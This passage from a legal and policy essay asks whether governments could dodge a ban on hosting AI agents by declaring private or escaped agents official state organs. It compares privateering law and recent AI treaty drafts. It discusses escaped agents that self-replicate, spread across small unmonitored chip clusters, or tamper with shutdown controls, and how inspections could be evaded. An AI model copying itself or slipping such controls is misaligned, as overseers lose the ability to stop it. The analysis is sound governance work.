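The shield protects the gang only from this program, and the American military and intelligence agencies can still act against it under their own powers. Enrolment would also make the gang a state organ under article 4, so its government would be responsible for all the gang's official hacking. Cooper and Chertoff read the presumption as a response to governments that use criminals as proxies and hide the connection, and a government that wants the shield has to stop hiding it.

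The definition excludes only groups that are "wholly" under a government's direction, so a group that keeps some independence is not protected. That test is close to the complete dependence that the judges looked for in *Nicaragua* and did not find, so the exclusion would not have covered the contras. A gang that takes occasional orders from a foreign intelligence service could be a private criminal group under the American program and, for the operations it was ordered to carry out, an agent of that state under article 8. Attacking it might then provoke the state behind it, and Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that such operations could escalate campaigns that American adversaries conduct together with cybercriminals.

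### State use in AI law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is one of the first broad AI laws. Article 2(3) leaves member states' national security powers untouched and excludes AI systems supplied or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities".

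The last phrase means the exemption depends on a system's purpose, not its owner. It covers a private contractor that runs a system only for an army, but not a tax office that runs one to check returns. The act's preamble adds that a military system falls under the act if somebody also uses it for civilian purposes or law enforcement. A European police force that copied the American program and described it as law enforcement, as the memorandum does, would probably not be exempt, but an intelligence service running the same software might be.

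A government would therefore gain little under the AI Act by declaring a private AI agent to be state property, but it could gain a lot by declaring that the agent served only national security. But in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the storage of phone and internet records, that a state cannot put a measure beyond EU law merely by saying that it protects national security. European courts could therefore at least review a state's claim about an AI agent, whereas Marcy complained in 1856 that no tribunal could review a state's account of its own navy. The AI Act's exemption is more explicit than the provisions in the 2020 case, though, so the ruling may not fully apply to it.

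Under article 3(1) of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, each party must apply the convention to AI activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". Parties must also address the risks from other private actors' AI activities, but they have more choice about how. An AI system with official status is therefore subject to stricter duties than a private one.

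Two exceptions then remove much of the state's most sensitive work from the convention. Under article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Article 3(4) has no such proviso: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A government that took over a private AI agent would owe the convention's full duties if it assigned the agent to a welfare office, but none if it assigned the agent to national defence.

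## Whether relabelling would empty a ban on state-hosted AI agents

No treaty in force or published draft seems to forbid states from hosting AI agents. The closest existing law is the duty of care that states arguably owe each other for agents on their territory. According to Just Security, the United Nations' voluntary norms for states' behaviour online also cover AI agents. Under one of those norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. But a state could follow that norm while sheltering any agent that had not yet done anything unlawful.

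Political interest in limits on AI has grown quickly. By late September 2026, a group of heads of state had published a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) also urged governments to limit this practice. But in December, Fauchet (2026) was still asking in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* whether companies, governments or an independent body would check any limits. Koh and Walton (2026) want lawyers to start work urgently on international rules, in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly,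 2026) argues that independent auditors could verify limits on the most advanced systems.

A ban on hosting is hypothetical, so its drafters could still choose the wording. Relabelling means declaring a private or uncontrolled agent to be an official part of the state so that a ban no longer covers it. Some wordings would be far easier to get around this way than others.

### What the closest texts ask of states

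The strictest published proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers want governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. It has two versions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States and China in charge. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, creates an international agency with a 15-member council. Both versions forbid training runs (the computations that create or change a model) above 10^24 operations and require international approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

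A government would gain nothing under either version by making a private project official, because each party promises not to carry out the forbidden training itself and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. Permission comes from the international body, and a state cannot grant it to its own project. This approach is close to Marcy's amendment of 1856, which would have stopped navies as well as privateers from capturing ordinary merchant ships.

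But neither version has a rule on hosting agents. The website version does forbid states to help with banned research, including by "hosting" it. An agent that has finished training, however, can run, copy itself and carry out tasks without further training. The agreement would cover such an agent only through its hardware rules. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI processor, would have to be in a declared building, which inspectors would monitor mainly for forbidden training.

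Scher and colleagues left this gap knowingly. They want governments to stop before anyone trains a system that is dangerous just to run, and they warn that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. They also name covert state-backed projects as one of the main threats to the agreement. A relabelled agent poses a different problem, because its host announces it and argues that the announcement makes it lawful.

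*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building the agents that states already use to obey their operators except when an instruction would break a chosen treaty. It explicitly sets aside agents that private actors deploy, though a private agent would presumably be covered once a state took it over. The state would then have to modify the agent to refuse unlawful instructions, which it could do only with copies it held. The article recognises that states and their agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty, but its remedy depends on the state having technical control of the agent, and that control is in doubt when a state relabels one.

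### Whether a state could authorise its way past a red line

AI researchers and campaigners have also proposed "red lines", limits that no AI system should cross. One of the most common would bar agents from copying themselves to new computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites 2026 work by Air and colleagues showing that language models can already hack and self-replicate autonomously.

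The published red lines on AI systems copying themselves mention human permission, which a government could give. Whether its permission would be enough depends on small differences in wording. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists "unauthorized self-replication" among the things AI systems must not do but does not specify who may authorise it, so a minister's approval would apparently be enough.

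The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that includes leading Chinese and Western scientists, adopted a stricter text in Beijing. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A decree approving all future copying would not be enough, because a person would also have to assist. The text also concerns what a system is able to do, and a government's later approval doesn't change whether an agent can copy itself unaided.

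The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. One of its examples would prohibit developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This most naturally means that the system must be unable to copy itself unless a human allows it. But a government could argue that the authorisation applies to development and deployment, which would exempt any official project by definition. A treaty would need to rule out that reading.

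Another of the campaign's examples, the "termination principle", has no exception for authorised systems. It would prohibit developing systems that humans cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control. A state could not meet this test by decree, because the test concerns what happens when somebody tries to stop the agent. But the principle covers only development, so a state that took in an agent somebody else had developed might not break it. The campaign also does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

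### Three wordings and three hosts

The history of privateering suggests three ways to word a ban on hosting. The first, a *shelter ban*, would follow the Declaration of Paris. Each state would promise not to let private agents, including agents that nobody runs, operate from its territory under its protection. The state's own agents would remain lawful, as warships did after 1856.

A *conduct ban* would follow the Marcy amendment. Each state would promise that no agent on its territory, whoever ran it, would do certain things, such as copying itself onto computers without their owners' consent.

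A *conditional ban*, modelled on Hague Convention VII, would let a state host an agent only if the agent was under the state's immediate control, carried marks that others could recognise, and appeared on a public list.

Now imagine three governments that host agents:

- **Host A** has taken over a company's agent. It holds the agent's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and it has shown inspectors that it can shut down every copy.
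- **Host B** has put an escaped agent on its list of official systems. It can stop the copies on its own servers, but others are running on private computers inside and outside its borders.
- **Host C** denied for months that any such agents were on its territory. After they attacked a foreign electricity grid, it announced that they had been acting for the state.

| | Shelter ban | Conduct ban | Conditional ban |
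|---|---|---|---|
| Host A | Lawful, because the agent now belongs to the state | Lawful unless the agent does something on the forbidden list | Lawful once the state has marked and listed the agent |
| Host B | Probably lawful on a literal reading | Breach as soon as a copy on its territory does something forbidden | Breach, because listing the copies does not give it control |
| Host C | Breach until it adopts the agents, if others can prove they were there. Probably lawful afterwards | Breach, if the list covers such attacks. The adoption helps to prove it | Breach before the adoption, and afterwards too unless it gains control |

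The shelter ban fails badly with Host B. Its agents do what they did before the government listed them, and the government can't stop any more of them than it could then. The only change is in what counts as "private", which the government decided for itself. Marcy made the same complaint in 1856 when he wrote that every nation had a right to decide which ships made up its navy.

Host A also escapes the shelter ban by changing the agent's status. This does little harm if the ban is meant to keep uncontrolled agents off the world's computers, because Host A takes firm control of the agent. But if states want the ban to deny rivals a powerful tool, they lose a great deal, much as Britain did when Germany sent out converted cruisers.

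Under the rules of attribution, a state that adopts an attack as its own becomes responsible for it. Host C, which adopted its agents late, could then argue that they had been official all along, so it had never sheltered private ones. This would usually leave it worse off, since it would escape a charge about hosting by accepting blame for the attack. But a government that meant to claim the attack anyway would lose nothing by making the argument.

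The conduct ban deals best with relabelling because it applies whatever the agent's status, but it would be politically difficult. Governments use software to spy on and sabotage each other, and some of it spreads by itself, as the malware Stuxnet did. The strongest cyber powers would have the same reason to refuse a broad conduct ban that Britain had to resist the Marcy amendment. They might accept a short list of banned conduct, such as unlimited self-copying, since agents that did this could turn on their hosts too.

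A conduct ban also applies only once an agent has done something wrong. Host B could lawfully shelter its escaped agent for a year and break the ban only when the agent first misbehaved. The law should work this way for most crimes, but the delay is more worrying if the agent has spent the year spreading to thousands of machines.

The conditional ban would apply to Host B before any harm occurred, because it requires the control that Host B lacks. But its drafters would have to decide what counts as one agent. The states that drafted Hague Convention VII could assume that a ship was one object in one place. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that AI agents can copy, split, merge and vanish. In their example, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a family's internet connection and consults agents from several other companies. Months later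 the FBI finds that the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can work out which agent approved this, partly because some of the agents no longer exist.

If a treaty tested each copy separately, Host B could list only the copies on its own servers, pass the test and disown the others. If the treaty tested all copies together, a single theft of the weights would put even Host A in breach, though its only fault was guarding them badly. A reasonable compromise might make a state answerable for every copy that descends from an agent it hosted, with lighter consequences if it reported the loss promptly. Host B would still be in breach, and Host A would have a reason to report a theft.

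The timing of a label matters too. Host C resembles a liner that collected coal in neutral ports as a merchant ship and then raised the naval flag at sea, which the 1907 convention neither allowed nor banned. Drafters could close this gap by starting official status only when the state publishes it, and by refusing the status to any agent already running on the state's territory without permission. Under those rules, Host C's announcement would have made Host C responsible for the attack but would not have made the agents lawful.

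### The Hague conditions for an AI agent

The six conditions of 1907 translate well into requirements for agents, except for the one about the crew. Outsiders could check compliance with only some of these requirements.

| Condition for a ship | Equivalent for an AI agent | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State authority, control and responsibility | One government body holds the weights, gives the orders and can stop every copy. The state accepts responsibility for the agent's acts | The acceptance of responsibility, easily. Control only in part |
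| 2. External marks | Every request the agent sends to another computer carries a digital signature that matches a key the government has published | Any agent that signs. A missing signature does not show whose agent it is |
| 3. Commissioned commander on the navy's list | A named official has the legal power and the technical means to stop the agent | The name and the legal power. The technical means only by inspection |
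| 4. Crew under military discipline | The human operators are under state discipline, and the agent cannot tamper with the controls that stop it | The law on operators. The controls only with access to the computers |
| 5. Laws and customs of war | The agent refuses instructions that break agreed rules, and it keeps records that investigators can read | Some breaches, from the victims' side. The cause only with the records |
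| 6. List of warships | A public register gives the agent's version, purpose, signing key and starting date before it runs | Each entry. Nobody can check from the register alone that it is complete |

Marks are the easiest part. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests so that the receiving site can verify that they came from the agent. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, offers a similar check. These signatures are harder to fake than a naval flag, since a raider captain could hoist another country's flag but an impostor cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key.

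A signature can show that an agent is official, but its absence proves very little. Host C would leave its agents unsigned until it wanted credit for what they did. Arbel and colleagues propose companies that AI agents run and humans own, and the law would treat an act as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. That may suit contracts but would be a poor rule for states, because a government could escape responsibility by leaving off the certificate. A hosting treaty should accept a signature as evidence that a state is responsible for an agent, but should not accept a missing signature as evidence that it isn't.

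Unsigned agents might still be at a practical disadvantage. Websites, banks and power companies could refuse to deal with any agent that did not identify itself, much as neutral ports once turned privateers away. This would work only if the practice were widely adopted, and some popular agents already ignore the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors.

Registers are also feasible. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, a 2026 Chinese government guide calls for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, how it was deployed and what it can do. Such a register would have trouble with agents that exist for only a few minutes, because software now creates, clones and deletes task-specific agents too quickly for each to have a practical permanent identity. A treaty could list the model, the responsible office and the signing key, and require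 the office to keep records of individual copies. The navy list worked in roughly this way, since it named ships and officers but not every crew member.

The crew condition has no close equivalent for AI agents. Naval discipline worked because sailors understood orders and feared punishment, and a state can rely on neither with an agent. The best substitute is probably a requirement that the controls for stopping an agent run on a separate system the agent cannot reach, as several governments and companies already recommend. Inspectors could examine those controls, but the treaty would then have to give foreigners access to some of a state's most sensitive computer systems. *Treaty-Following AI* calls this a serious obstacle to AI agreements, because monitoring that reassures other states can also reveal secrets to them.

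Control matters most and is the hardest condition to verify. Inspectors could run a drill in which the government orders every copy to stop at an agreed hour, while observers abroad watch for signed requests. If the requests stop, the government can probably stop the copies it knows about. But the drill could miss unlisted copies, which need not sign their requests, and dormant copies, which send none.

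The strongest evidence of control would be that the weights had never left a guarded building. MIRI's website version lists methods that could help establish this, such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a declared computation to see whether the results match. Host A could pass such a check if it had held the agent securely from the start. If the weights had already leaked, no government could show convincingly that it controlled every copy. A strict control condition would therefore permanently exclude nearly all escaped agents, which seems right.

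### What ships needed and agents do not

Material limits, above all the shortage of guns in 1914, did much to keep the number of converted cruisers small. A government that declares an AI agent official faces no comparable limits. It needs no guns, crew or port, and it could list ten thousand copies in one decree and remove them the next day if they became embarrassing.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also copy the file quickly, whereas a shipyard took months to build a freighter that could become one raider. So if relabelling worked legally, it could happen on a scale that no navy of the world wars could have matched. The small number of converted raiders is therefore weak evidence that a shelter ban on AI agents would hold up in practice.

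An agent still needs computers, and every computer is on some state's territory or under its jurisdiction. Chips are the nearest equivalent to the guns of 1914, because they are physical, expensive and fairly easy to trace from the factory. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. They think monitoring is practical because developers need thousands of chips to train the most advanced models.

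But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Under MIRI's rules, clusters below the threshold could stay outside monitored buildings as long as nobody linked them into larger ones. An escaped agent could run one copy on each of many small clusters. Scher and colleagues also estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, ordinary consumer machines would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Chips will probably be a useful constraint for some years, but a weaker one than guns were.

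Location also limits an agent less than it limited a privateer. A ban on hosting would shut agents out of countries much as the Declaration of Paris shut privateers out of harbours. But an agent on servers in one country can act in almost any other, so it needs only one state willing to host it. A single holdout with plenty of chips, or a single member that could relabel freely, might damage a hosting ban more than the United States damaged the Declaration by staying out.

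### What official status costs the host

Defenders of a simple shelter ban can fairly reply that when a government makes an agent one of its organs, it becomes responsible for what the agent does, even if the agent disobeys, as Russia was for the *Peterburg* in 1904.

On this argument, Host B has made a foolish decision. It has accepted responsibility for copies that it can't stop, on machines it can't find, and any of them might attack a country that will then demand compensation from Host B. Most governments would presumably refuse to do this. The prospect of liability should also lead a host that does adopt an agent to control it better.

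The argument probably works against careless relabelling but is less persuasive against a powerful or reckless government. Just Security notes that international law has no central enforcement mechanism and that political divisions often paralyse the UN Security Council. An injured state can sue if a court has jurisdiction, or impose sanctions, but a host with nuclear weapons or a large economy may decide it can tolerate both.

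State responsibility also applies only after the harm is done. Britain got the *Malacca* back, and compensation could have made up for most of what its owners lost. An agent that has spread through thousands of computers is harder to recall than a ship, and its host may be no more able to remove it than anyone else. If the ban is meant to prevent irreversible harm, a right to compensation is a poor substitute for it.

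Official status also has a benefit for the host to weigh against the liability, because it can protect an agent from other states. According to Just Security, international law protects agents that perform inherently governmental functions, which include healthcare and transport. The American hacking program of August 2026 likewise excludes groups that are part of a foreign government. A foreign agency that would readily delete a private agent's copies might hesitate once a government had listed them, because the deletion could look like an attack on that government.

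Relabelling therefore has a downside for the state, but it is smallest for the governments that other states would worry about most. A treaty could increase that downside by separating the two effects of a declaration. Once a state claimed an agent, it would immediately become responsible for it, but the agent would gain no protection until somebody outside the government had confirmed that the state controlled it.

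### Who would judge a claim of control

In 1856 Marcy saw no tribunal that could decide whether a ship was really part of a navy, and a hosting ban would leave the same gap. The simplest way to fill it is to let each government certify its own agents. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have developers show domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. This is sensible for companies, but when the government hosts the agent, the authority and the developer belong to the same state, so Host B would be assessing its own agent.

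Rival states could judge for themselves, as neutral governments did with converted cruisers, with help from their intelligence agencies. But they would have political reasons to doubt an enemy and believe an ally. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests an impartial technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

MIRI's two versions show how much the choice of judge matters. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of the United States and China and approves inspections by consensus, so either government could block an official inspection of its own agents. Each would still use its own intelligence services to check on the other. That may be the only arrangement the two would accept, but it would be of little use against a false claim by one of them.

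In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, a majority of the 15-member council can order an inspection, and the five permanent members of the Security Council hold seats but have no veto. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If inspectors come, the state must let them in within 24 hours, and until then officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The inspected state has some influence because it must approve the inspectors.

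These deadlines would work fairly well for a warehouse full of chips but much less well for software, because a host could delete copies or move them over a network in far less than a day, even while officials searched vehicles at the gate. A hosting treaty would need records that the host could not alter, preferably with copies held outside the country.

Assigning the burden of proof in advance would also help. Both MIRI versions presume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without international authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A hosting treaty could similarly presume that a state does not control an agent until the state shows otherwise. Host B would then fail without anyone having to find the missing copies. The presumption would be hard on an honest government with poor IT management, but that government could avoid the problem by not hosting the agent.

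If the judges found a claim false, the website version would let the council demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or destroy the computers itself, and the council would review the action only afterwards. MIRI wrote these measures to stop a superintelligence that could kill everyone. They would be far out of proportion for an ordinary agent, and a treaty that relied on them would probably go unenforced. The IDAIS statement from Beijing suggests a milder penalty, which is to cut states off from global markets unless an international audit finds that their domestic rules meet a common standard.

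The consequences should also depend on whether the host lied or was mistaken. Host A might honestly believe that it held every copy and then discover that a contractor had taken one home. If the treaty punished this as severely as fraud, Host A would have a strong reason to keep quiet while the copy spread. Prompt disclosure should therefore reduce the penalty, but not the duty to help other states find and delete the copy.

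A hosting treaty also needs a rule on the agent's legal status. It could follow the rule for mutinous warships and treat an agent as private once its state can no longer stop it. The agent would lose any protection that came with official status, so other governments could delete copies on their own territory without offending the host. The host would still be responsible for having let the agent loose.
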